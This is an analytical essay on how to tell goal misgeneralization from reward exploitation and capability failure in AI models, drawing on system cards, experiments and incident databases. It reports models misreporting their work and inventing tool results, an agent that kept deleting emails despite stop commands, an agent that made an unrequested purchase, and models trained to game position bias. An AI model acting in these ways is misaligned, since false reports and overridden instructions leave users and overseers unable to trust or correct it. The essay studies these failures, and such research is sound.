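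Outsiders can partly test these explanations because they predict different behavior. If fake calls earned rewards, o3 should sometimes invent calls even when the tool works and would be easy to use. If it learned from correct feedback to report success, it should invent calls mostly when a tool is missing or broken. If it is imitating programmers, it should also claim to have done things only a person could do, such as trying the code on a laptop.

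According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company evaluated factual hallucinations separately from input hallucinations, which include pretending to have a tool. Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. Reducing hallucination was a core objective of its training, so the improvement could have come from teaching it about more kinds of situation, correcting a reward, or both.

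OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, including by reporting actions and checks it had not carried out. In another test, the search tool was unavailable for a task that would normally need it, and Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to prevent such deception, and it does not expect the coding rates to match those in ordinary use.

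OpenAI considers this kind of deception a plausible sign that a model generally puts completing the task ahead of other safety considerations. Completing the task, whatever else it sacrifices, is a reasonable proxy goal to investigate, since a model pursuing it would be expected to make false reports in both tests. But a faulty reward could have taught the model the same priority. Kalai and colleagues point out that giving a model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess whenever the search fails.

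Astra's better results don't establish the cause either. OpenAI changed several parts of training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, and does not separate their effects. If better grading produced the improvement, the earlier reward was probably at fault. If OpenAI had only added examples of broken tools, the earlier feedback might have been correct but incomplete.

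### What would show goal misgeneralization

A convincing case of goal misgeneralization would have to meet three conditions. First, training must have rewarded the model for admitting when it did not know the answer. Second, the model must have been able to do so in the new situation. Third, it must have confidently invented an answer there because training had not covered that kind of situation.

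No published case meets all three. The o1-preview transcript comes closest on ability, since the model had identified the problem itself, but OpenAI has not published the relevant rewards. The tests on Claude and Astra measure invention more systematically, but the rewards are unknown there too. OpenAI reports that some of its alignment tests were outside Astra's training and that it built several after training had finished. It says that two tests of obeying restrictions were among those built later, but it doesn't say whether the coding and search tests were outside training or built after it.

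A developer could settle many of these cases by finding the training tasks in which a tool failed and comparing the scores for honest and invented reports. If invented reports scored well, the case is reward exploitation. If training included no such failures and the model had earned rewards for admitting ignorance on other tasks, goal misgeneralization becomes the leading explanation.

Outsiders could construct a case by training an open model on factual questions, including many it could not answer, with a penalty for wrong answers large enough that bad guesses would lower its expected score. They would then confirm that it admits ignorance on new factual questions, and give it a task with a broken search tool. If it invented search results, they could apply the capability test by briefly fine-tuning it on examples of a different broken tool. Without that test, they could not rule out that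 the model was unable to recognise this kind of ignorance, a real possibility given Kamiński and colleagues' unresolved result on "known unknowns".

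## Re-examining cases filed as capability errors

A model can score low on a task because it isn't good enough at it or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. People usually conclude that the failure is a capability error, often with the low score as their only evidence. Krakovna told Hadshar in an interview that the two causes can be hard to tell apart.

### The ruler and the tumour

Hadshar cites Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, for her example of a classifier that learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of a malignant tumour. Such an error is hard to recognise. Suppose that half the tumours in the training photographs were malignant, and that a ruler lay beside 90% of the malignant ones and 10% of the benign ones. A classifier that looked only for rulers would be right 90% of the time. At a hospital whose staff put a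 ruler in half of all photographs, whatever the diagnosis, its accuracy would fall to 50%. A classifier that could not interpret the new photographs at all would also score 50%.

A tester can distinguish a classifier that relies on rulers from an incapable one by showing each the same tumour with and without a ruler. The first will change its diagnosis to malignant when the ruler appears, while the second won't change in any consistent direction. The ruler can be added digitally. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), a study of how to remove such biases from melanoma classifiers, superimposed rulers on plain photographs from an existing set of 130 lesions. An earlier team had found no statistically significant difference between superimposed rulers and real ones.

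The two failures need different remedies. Sharper photographs would help a classifier that couldn't make out the tumours, but they would only make a classifier that looks for rulers better at finding them. Ngo and colleagues make a similar point about systems that plan by predicting the results of their actions and scoring them. If the scoring is biased, better predictions make the system pursue the wrong goal more competently.

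### Telling a habit from a guess

The same confusion is easy to reproduce with multiple-choice tests, which language models often take. On a test of 100 four-option questions, with the right answer at A, B, C and D 25 times each, a model that always picks A scores 25%, about the same as a model that guesses at random.

The tester can tell the two kinds of model apart by asking each question four times and rotating the options so that each option appears once in every position. This also identifies a third kind of model, which chooses the same wrong answer wherever it appears.

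| Model | Letter it picks across the four versions | Option it picks | Right answers out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | A every time | A different one each time | Exactly 1 |
| Guesses | Varies | Varies | 1 on average |
| Believes a wrong answer | Changes as the option moves | The same wrong one each time | 0 |

A model may follow a habit only some of the time. Suppose it picks A out of habit on a share *h* of questions and answers the rest correctly with probability *c*, regardless of where the right answer is. Its accuracy is *h* + (1 − *h*)*c* when the right answer is at A and (1 − *h*)*c* when it is elsewhere. The difference is *h*. If the model scores 70% when the right answer is at A and 30% when it isn't, *h* is 40% and *c* is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. If the right answer is at A a quarter of the time, its overall score would be 40%, which understates how many answers it can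 work out.

### Training with the right answer always at A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, created such a habit on purpose. They turned a public set of school mathematics problems into four-option questions, using a language model to write wrong answers that reflected common mistakes. One version of the 1,266 training questions always had the right answer at A, and the other had the same questions and options in shuffled order. They then ran reinforcement learning on ten open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, rewarding the correct letter and answer format but not the quality of the reasoning.

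Because the correct answer was always option A in training, "solve the problem" and "pick A" earned the same reward. Every rewarded answer was correct, so a check of the labels would have found nothing wrong, but many of the models picked A on 135 new questions with shuffled options. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored about 26% and picked A 99% of the time, compared with about 67% and 33% after training on shuffled options. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly stayed accurate and did not default to A, although size alone did not determine which models were susceptible. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, while its rate of picking A rose from 26% to 94%.

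The accuracy figures cannot show whether Llama 3.1 8B could still do the mathematics. If it picked A out of habit 92% of the time and otherwise answered as well as before, it would score about 30%. If it had lost the ability and guessed whenever it didn't follow the habit, it would score 25%. With 135 questions, that difference is too small to tell the two cases apart.

The models' written reasoning is better evidence. One question asked how much more one juice box cost than another. Qwen2.5 3B correctly worked out $2, which was option D, and then answered A. Mishra and colleagues counted the answers in which the reasoning reached the right number but the model chose the wrong letter:

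| Model | Trained on shuffled options | Trained with the answer at A | After retraining on shuffled options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% | 29% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 16% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 3% | 3% |

In the first three models, many errors were clearly not capability failures. The count for Llama 3.2 1B didn't rise, so it isn't evidence that this model could have answered the questions it got wrong. A language model acting as judge found many more mismatches, including 66% for Qwen2.5 3B. But it also found them in 31% of answers from Gemma 3 1B after training on shuffled options, so it may have overcounted.

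The order of the training stages may have made these mismatches more likely. The models gave only a letter in the first stage and gave the letter before the reasoning in the second, so they had already learned to choose without reasoning by the time they had to reason first.

### How far the habit carried

Mishra and colleagues also gave the models 50 general knowledge questions from the MMLU test, on subjects such as biology and formal logic. Qwen2.5 1.5B picked A on an average of 77% of them, compared with 27% after training on shuffled options. In one run of Qwen2.5 3B, the share of A answers rose from 34% to 82%. The researchers treat these results as only indicative because the test was small.

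The researchers also asked the models to choose between a career killing people for money and one doing honest work. When killing was option A, the biased Qwen2.5 1.5B chose it in 84% of 50 attempts. When the researchers swapped the options, it never chose killing. The swap shows that the model was choosing by the option's letter, though the first version alone could have suggested that it had acquired violent values. Most of the larger models almost never chose killing.

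Another 200 training steps on shuffled mathematics questions removed the habit of picking A unevenly. Two of the Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still picked A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, and when killing was option A, the model still chose it in 70% of attempts. A developer who checked only mathematics scores after such a repair could therefore miss the habit elsewhere.

Mishra and colleagues call the result a language-model instance of goal misgeneralization because it has the same structure as CoinRun, with option A in place of the end of the level. They also say the language-model literature calls the broader family of failures reward hacking, and they use that term in their title. Sorting papers by title would therefore place this one under the wrong cause.

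Picking A is a very simple goal, though, and a critic could say it fails the requirement that the goal be non-trivial. The models' correct reasoning shows that they kept their capabilities, but it doesn't make the goal less trivial. The experiment is still good evidence that correct feedback can produce what looks like incompetence. It can't show how often this happens by accident, because Mishra and colleagues deliberately used an unusually strong confound, and no developer is likely to put every right answer at A.

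### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If many capability errors concealed wrong goals, models would tend to make the same mistake each time they repeated a task. Hägele and colleagues measured this in *The Hot Mess of AI*, and their results mostly count against the idea. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if all the error comes from scatter.

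The two models that score 25% have the same average error but different error-incoherence. Each answer is represented by a 1 on the chosen letter and a 0 on the others, and its error is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer. A wrong answer has an error of 2 and a right one has an error of 0, so both models average 1.5. For the model that always picks A, all of this error is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The guesser's average answer puts ¼ on each letter, so its bias² is (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75. The other 0.75 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. Hägele and colleagues use a logarithmic version of the formula for their main multiple-choice results, and report that the squared version gives qualitatively similar ones.

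Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on scientific and general knowledge questions, SWE-bench coding tasks, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For the coding tasks, they compared which unit tests each model's code passed on each attempt.

On all of these tasks, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The half with longer reasoning was about as accurate as the other half, but its errors were noticeably more incoherent. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than the effect of natural variation between attempts.

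The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy general knowledge questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. In an artificial task, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger ones had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

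### Does inconsistency rule out a wrong goal?

*Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post by forum user RobertM, objects that a broken model which always gives the same answer counts as perfectly "coherent" by the paper's measure. It also argues that the smaller networks' bias in the artificial task came from a lack of ability, so its decline reveals little about wrong goals. One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that some of the writing overstated the implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure. Sohl-Dickstein, another author, defended the main findings. He accepted that the relationship with model size is complex, but called the one with task length extremely robust.

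*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* points out that a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a long one could justify more. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers because of the questions, whatever model was answering. This weakens the claim that longer reasoning itself makes a model's answers more varied, but the errors on long tasks are still inconsistent, and that inconsistency is what matters for classifying them.

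A more serious limitation for classification is that error-incoherence measures variance as a share of total error, not as an amount. Suppose the error on short tasks is 10, with 5 from bias² and 5 from variance, and the error on long tasks is 40, with 10 from bias² and 30 from variance. Error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, but bias², the consistent part of the error, doubles. There could be more wrong goals to find on the long tasks even though such goals explain a smaller share of the failures.

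The division into bias and variance also doesn't match the division between wrong goals and incompetence. A learned false fact counts as bias even though no wrong goal caused it. The varying birthdays would be consistent with a proxy goal of always answering, but that goal shows up as variance. A commenter on RobertM's post gives the example of a game player whose best strategy is to randomize its moves, which the measure would treat as highly incoherent.

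Still, as another commenter argues, a system like the CoinRun agent should fail the same way on each attempt, because it is capable of reaching the goal it has learned to pursue. If a proxy goal favours a particular answer, scattered errors are good evidence that the model has not learned that goal.

Hägele and colleagues split bias into two parts, one from a faulty training objective and one from the model's average departure from that objective. Goal misgeneralization would fall in the second part, along with other consistent errors. Hägele and colleagues did not measure the two parts separately because they believe faulty rewards played no meaningful role in their tasks.

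The research used test questions and coding problems, which are among the tasks developers train models on most, so goal misgeneralization is unlikely to appear there. According to Anthropic, the research also dates from the summer of 2025, so it isn't direct evidence about current models. It gives good reason to expect that most errors on long, difficult tasks don't conceal a wrong goal, but only weak reason to expect that none do.

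### Checks to run on a capability error

An investigator should begin by repeating the task with the model's usual randomness switched on, since without it the model may give the same answer every time, whatever the cause of the error. On a four-option question, a guesser will pick the same letter five times in a row only about 0.4% of the time, so five runs are enough to rule out pure guessing, though not to measure a partial habit. For tasks with definite answers, the investigator can also take the most common answer from many runs. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers but bias did not change, so an error that remains in the most common answer is a consistent one.

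The next check is to change only the feature that the model may be following, such as the order of the options in a test or the presence of the ruler in a photograph. If no feature stands out, the investigator can reword the question in several ways and see what the wrong answers have in common. It helps to run both the original and the changed version, because either one alone would have been misleading for the career question.

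The investigator should then try to bring out the intended behaviour, first by prompting. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the model makes its decision. If the error disappears, the post would attribute it to the model losing track of the instruction during a long task. The post predicts, without testing this, that most incoherent errors have the same cause. A successful reminder shows that the model was capable of the task, but it could also work on a model that remembered the instruction and favoured another goal. The investigator should therefore also try a much shorter version of the task without the reminder, because forgetting should then be rarer, while a wrong goal should still affect the model's behaviour.

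If prompting doesn't help, brief fine-tuning might. The investigator should also test the fine-tuned model on different material, because retrained models sometimes kept picking A outside mathematics.

| Result of the checks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Errors scatter and follow no common feature | Capability failure, or a goal that leaves the exact answer open |
| The same wrong content appears in every order and wording | A false belief or a missing fact |
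| Errors follow one feature, and the model does the task after a prompt or brief fine-tuning | A candidate for goal misgeneralization |
| Errors follow one feature, but nothing brings out the intended behaviour | Probably a capability failure with a default answer |

The last row matters because language models are known to favour certain positions in multiple-choice questions even without the kind of training Mishra and colleagues used. A model that can't solve a problem may default to option A.

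A candidate that passes these checks still needs its training signal examined. If a model habitually picks option A, a developer could count how often A was the right answer in the training questions and check whether the rewards ever favoured A when it was wrong. Rewards that did so would point to reward exploitation rather than goal misgeneralization.

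## What incident databases and reporting laws count

An investigator can look for the cause of a failure only if someone has recorded the failure, and for outsiders that record is usually an entry in a public incident database. A case of goal misgeneralization may never be entered in one, and if it is, the entry may omit everything that would identify the cause.

### From a customer's complaint to a database entry

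Suppose an online shop uses a language model to handle refunds. The refund system always worked during training, and raters correctly rewarded the model for telling customers that their money was on its way. They would have marked down a false promise, but they never saw one. One day the refund system stops working, and the model tells 400 customers that it has paid them. It could have reported the fault, since it does so when a developer adds a one-line reminder to its prompt. This hypothetical failure is goal misgeneralization because the model was pursuing a proxy goal of ending each conversation with good news.

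Someone first has to notice the false message, and automated monitoring may not flag it because it looks exactly like a true one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

The people who notice must then think the failure harmful enough to pursue. Most customers would complain to the shop, get their money and forget about it. Only the shop would know how many had complained.

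The case also needs a public report to be counted. The AI Incident Database, the best-known catalogue of such failures, relies mainly on media reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). A journalist might write about one customer who missed a rent payment and say that the chatbot had "lied" or "hallucinated". The story would describe the harm well but wouldn't mention training, because neither the customer nor the shop knows about it.

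Editors then decide whether to admit the case. The database accepts events in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment, so the missed rent payment would qualify. But the 400 false messages would probably become one entry. Paeth and colleagues describe a proposal to catalogue an incident as a "variant" of a known one if it involves the same system and causes and similar harms. One entry can represent a single event or a failure that affected thousands of people.

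Which incidents enter the database also depends on where its editors look. The database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, including a large cluster from Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that this cluster exists partly because he searched the local news there, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the database with a similar catalogue, the AIAAIC repository. They found 16 incidents with "agent" in the title in the database and 20 in the repository, but only six appeared in both.

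Finally, a person or program classifies the entry using the published reports. By then, the refund case is described as a chatbot giving false information, and nothing in the file links the error to the chatbot's training.

Real entries have the same gap. In Incident 1542, an AI agent built on OpenClaw began deleting the emails of a Meta employee who works on AI alignment, and continued despite her repeated commands to stop. Wang and colleagues report that it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. They classify the incident as an "intervention or handoff failure", which is a symptom label.

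At least three causes fit the account. The software may not have passed her commands to the model while the model was working. The model may have received them but lost track of them, which would be a capability failure. Or it may have learned from correct rewards to finish any task it starts, which would be goal misgeneralization. A full log would show whether the commands reached the model, but only the developer's records could show what training had rewarded.

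### Causes in the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme

The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, and different groups apply them to the same incidents. The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme is the one designed to record technical causes. Its "goals" field records the tasks that people deployed a system to do, such as translation or face recognition, not the goals that the system learned, so searching it won't find goal misgeneralization.

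*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, describes how annotators label the causes of incidents. An annotator identifies the system's task from news reports, then draws on earlier incidents involving the same task and on expert knowledge to infer how the system was built and why it failed. The annotator marks each label "known" if it is almost certainly right and "potential" if it is probably right.

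In the worked example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". According to the reports, Facebook used neural networks, and Arabic dialects are hard to translate. The annotator inferred from this and similar incidents that biased and limited training data were the causes.

That inference is reasonable, but the method works less well for causes nobody has recorded before. An annotator who consults earlier incidents will find the labels other annotators used. If none of those labels refers to a learned goal, the next case of a model learning the wrong goal is likely to get a more familiar label.

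Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of AI incidents. Their first batch of annotations covered 41 incidents, or 12.4% of the database at the time, with an average of 3.78 technical causes each. Even expert annotators marked about 51% of the labels as only "potential". Paeth and colleagues report that by 2024 the labeling scheme covered 188 of more than 750 incidents.

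The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page gave these as the commonest technical causes in July 2026:

| "Known" cause | Incidents | "Potential" cause | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
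| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

"Generalization failure" is the label closest to goal misgeneralization, but it also covers systems that stop working in new conditions. The CoinRun agent and the program that memorised one route through a maze would both get this label. The 68 incidents with this label are a sensible place to look for goal misgeneralization, but the total is not a count of such cases. Many probably don't involve language models. Across the whole scheme, autonomous driving is the most common known task, with 37 incidents, while chatbots account for 18.

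None of the labels in the table refers to a learned goal. The page shows only the five most common labels in each field, and Pittaras and McGregor let annotators create new ones, so a less common label for learned goals could exist. Anyone can download the whole database and search for one. Finding none would be only weak evidence that the failure is rare, because annotators would seldom have had enough information to use such a label.

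Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that incident compilers can't get from facts that nobody can get any longer. Developers usually don't publish the ratings used to train a chatbot, so compilers can't see them. Nobody can recover a conversation that wasn't logged. Stricter reporting rules could therefore settle only some of the undecided cases.

### The MIT scheme and its eight unexplained incidents

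A second scheme comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects AI risks from published sources and sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Goal misgeneralization appears by name in the definition of subdomain 7.1, which covers AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. Under that definition, people may introduce such behaviour during design and development, "such as through reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation".

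The subdomain therefore combines two causes that this kind of investigation needs to separate. Investigators would have to answer the four questions even about an incident that belongs in 7.1 before counting it as goal misgeneralization.

Very few incidents are in 7.1 anyway. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page showed these figures in July 2026:

| Group | Incidents |
|---|---|
| All classified incidents | 988 |
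| Domain 7, AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 |
| Subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | 253 |
| The other four subdomains of domain 7 together | 8 |

The eight incidents are the difference between the two figures above. They fall under subdomain 7.1 or the subdomains for dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency, and AI welfare and rights, so 7.1 contains between zero and eight incidents, or at most 0.8% of the total.

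A copy of the AI Incident Database page from August has the same figures. They are incomplete, since Wang and colleagues found 1,505 incidents in the database in June. The MIT AI Risk Repository team now says it has classified all of them, but its summary describes trends rather than giving a new total for each subdomain. According to the summary, the share attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Reports about systems that generate images, video and voices grew to about half of all incidents over roughly the same period, so the share could have fallen without such failures becoming rarer.

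The definitions may explain much of the imbalance within domain 7. Subdomain 7.3 is for systems that fail to perform reliably or effectively "under varying conditions", which accurately describes the CoinRun agent. The definition of 7.1 mentions manipulation, deception and seeking power. A classifier given only the information that an agent had run past a coin would have little reason to choose 7.1.

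The chatbot that announced refunds it had not paid might fall outside domain 7, under subdomain 3.1 (false or misleading information), which has 105 incidents. Flattery that encouraged a dangerous plan could go under exposure to toxic content, which includes harmful advice, or under overreliance. The classification allows only one subdomain per incident, so an incident recorded under its symptom is not also counted under its cause.

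MIT also has a "causal taxonomy", but it doesn't cover this kind of cause. It records whether a human or an AI system was mainly responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. It classes choosing poor training data as a human cause and a decision by the system as an AI cause. The refund case could reasonably be either, since the model made the false promises and the developer left broken refund systems out of its training.

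### How reliable the machine-assigned labels are

Language models assigned the MIT labels. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how well they do this. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then agreed on a final answer for each. Eight language models classified the same incidents. One of them was Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time.

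On subdomains, some models fell short of the human baseline by about one incident in ten, a difference the researchers don't consider meaningful in such a small sample. One model, Opus 4.6, gave the same classification 94% of the time when it repeated the task, averaged over all the schemes in the study.

These results are encouraging evidence that a program can replace a human reader, but they are much less informative about causes. The reviewers had instructions to use only the incident reports, so if a report omitted the cause, the reviewers and the models could agree and all be wrong. Only two of the ten incidents came from domain 7, too few to show how often a model puts a 7.1 case in 7.3. Even a small error rate would matter, because moving 3% of the 253 incidents out of 7.3 would double the eight in the other subdomains.

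The MIT AI Risk Repository plans to run a larger study and reclassify the whole database. It also suggests having models score each category's relevance to an incident instead of choosing one category. The refund case could then score high for false information and moderate for a conflict of goals. This would keep more candidates visible, but the score for a conflict of goals would still be a guess, because the scoring model would have no information about how the system in the incident was trained.

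### What the law requires developers to report

Mandatory reporting could avoid some of these losses because the reporting company has the training records. But the company only has to report what the law defines as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main definitions, including the one from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose wording others have adopted. The last column gives an interpretation, not a legal ruling, of how each definition applies to the missed rent payment.

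| Rule | What counts | Must harm have occurred? | Refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Yes | Possibly, as harm to property |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | Probably not, because the harm is too small |
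| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception of the developer | Yes, except for deception | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same as in California | Yes, except for deception | No |

Article 73 requires companies to report incidents, which the OECD definition does not do by itself. The deadline depends on the harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have set a far higher bar of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

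The deception clause in SB 53 is the only part of these rules that could cover a wrong goal before anyone is hurt. It applies only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The refund model deceived customers, not its developer, so the clause doesn't apply. It might apply to a model that had learned to finish tasks by any means and hid its actions from a monitor that would have stopped it, provided the risk was great enough. The clause covers behaviour whatever its cause, so it would apply equally if a faulty reward had taught the model to do this. Reports under SB 53 could include a few severe cases of goal misgeneralization, but they would omit the ordinary ones, and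 someone would still have to work out which of the reported cases were goal misgeneralization.

### Near misses

If the shop's staff had spotted the false messages within an hour and paid every customer by hand, nobody would have lost anything, but the model's proxy goal would have been the same. This near miss would be as informative for a count of causes as the missed rent payment.

Databases and laws differ on whether to count near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts them, including cases of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Paeth and colleagues explain that it separately records "issues", which are harms that have not yet occurred or been detected. The AIAAIC repository also accepts events that could have caused harm. The OECD's definition of an incident and the EU's definition of a serious incident both exclude near misses.

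The OECD has a separate category for near misses, called "hazards", and the database's editors expect to align their "issues" category with it. But hazards can also be much less concrete than near misses. For example, the OECD's online monitor lists a warning from Anthropic about existential risk as a hazard, with the automatically generated explanation that the warning was credible and no harm had occurred. In October 2026 the monitor listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards combined. To count near misses, a reader would have to separate them from both the incidents and the general warnings.

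Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Dixon and Frase, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), have argued for mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses. One objection is that this would burden companies and the authorities that read the reports. The objection has some merit for goal misgeneralization, because thousands of brief reports of odd behaviour would do little to identify causes unless they included information about training.

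### Whether report forms cover the training cause

Sidhu and colleagues compare three approaches to reporting, and none, as they describe them, includes a specific question about whether training rewarded the behaviour.

The European Commission's template includes the open questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" A company can give a provisional answer first and the root cause in a final report. A conscientious developer could explain that its ratings had been correct but had never covered a broken refund system, while another could describe only the symptom by writing "the model produced inaccurate output."

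The OECD's framework distinguishes a direct cause from a contributing factor and offers categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. Reporters can also describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. They could file goal misgeneralization under the data, because the training examples were too narrow, or under the model, because it learned the wrong goal from them. Reports of the same failure could therefore end up in different categories.

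CSET's proposal includes technical documents such as system cards and datasheets. A datasheet describes the training data in general, so it might show that the data covered refunds, but it would rarely show how raters had scored a particular kind of answer.

Two more questions would supply most of the missing information: whether training had included similar situations, and how the behaviour had scored in them. The answers would often be enough to distinguish reward exploitation from goal misgeneralization. The form would also need a "not known" option, because a developer may not have kept the scores.

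Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) that comes close to this. It traces incidents involving AI agents to three kinds of factor: the system, including its training data and learning methods; its context, such as the tools it could use; and errors in its reasoning, such as misreading a request. It also specifies the logs an investigator would need to tell which factors applied. However, the framework is a method for investigators, and companies have no duty to provide the information it calls for.

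### Classifications built from incident reports

Some recent researchers have tried deriving categories from the incident reports themselves. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) analyses 499 public incidents and records the harm, the underlying failure and the people affected separately, so an entry can include both a symptom and a cause. The paper attributes most of the incidents to how people used the system. This attribution is useful for preventing harm, but it can stop an investigation too early. If the shop had deployed its model without checking that refunds were paid, its carelessness and the model's proxy goal would both have contributed.

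Wang and colleagues went further to avoid guessing at causes. They began with 3,754 records from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository and kept 695 incidents in which an AI agent had failed in its dealings with people. Their definition of an agent includes many chatbots. They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, using observable evidence from the reports rather than inferred intentions, and gave an incident several labels if the evidence supported them.

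This made the labels fairly reliable. Two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents, and their agreement on the kinds of failure ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The drawback is that all 12 labels describe symptoms. The most common, with 261 incidents, is "boundary violation", in which an agent does more than the user asked. In one such incident, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it instead bought a dozen for about $31.

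Goal misgeneralization is one possible explanation. If the shopping tasks in Operator's training had always ended with a wanted purchase, "buy the item" would have earned the same reward as "do what the user asked". But Operator may instead have misunderstood the request, or a faulty reward may have favoured completed purchases. The same label covers an agent that attacked a software maintainer in a public post after he rejected its code. The label doesn't identify what either agent learned in training.

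One subcategory, "goal drift", sounds more like a cause. Wang and colleagues use the term for an agent that gradually moves away from its objective. Their example is a Claude model that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers persuaded it to cut prices to zero, give away stock and buy a live fish, until the business went broke. The model may have learned to please whoever it was talking to, which would usually have served its developer's purposes in training. But ratings that favoured agreeable answers could have taught it the same habit, so the case could be either goal misgeneralization or reward exploitation.

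The classification also leaves out some cases an investigator would want. Wang and colleagues excluded 52 candidates because the agent had not caused an actual failure or harm. They also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that should have been included. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, in addition to the 695 it found.

They conclude that the form a failure takes depends heavily on how people deploy an agent, including how much it does before a person checks its work. The shop therefore has good reason to require confirmation from the refund system before the model can promise a payment. That check would prevent the false promise without changing the goal behind it, so it wouldn't show that the model's training was sound. If the check worked, it would also stop the complaints, and no public database would include the failure. Companies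 may know of such cases, but METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that they may also have missed or withheld much more serious ones than those in its collection.

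## What evaluations and developers' reports count

Developers and outside evaluators can test for failures instead of waiting for someone to report them. They can repeat a test many times, read the model's reasoning and publish how often it fails. But they design most tests around a kind of behaviour, such as inventing facts or cheating on a coding task, so most of their figures also measure how often a behaviour occurs, whatever its cause.

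### The categories in system cards

Developers publish reports called system cards with new models. The table below lists some categories that Anthropic and OpenAI have used in them. The last column shows how a model could fail each test if its proxy goal were to make its work look finished.

| Developer and model | What the test measures | How the proxy goal could cause a failure |
|---|---|---|
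| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Hard-coding the answers to tests | Passing the tests makes unfinished code look finished |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Factual hallucinations | An invented fact fills a gap in the answer |
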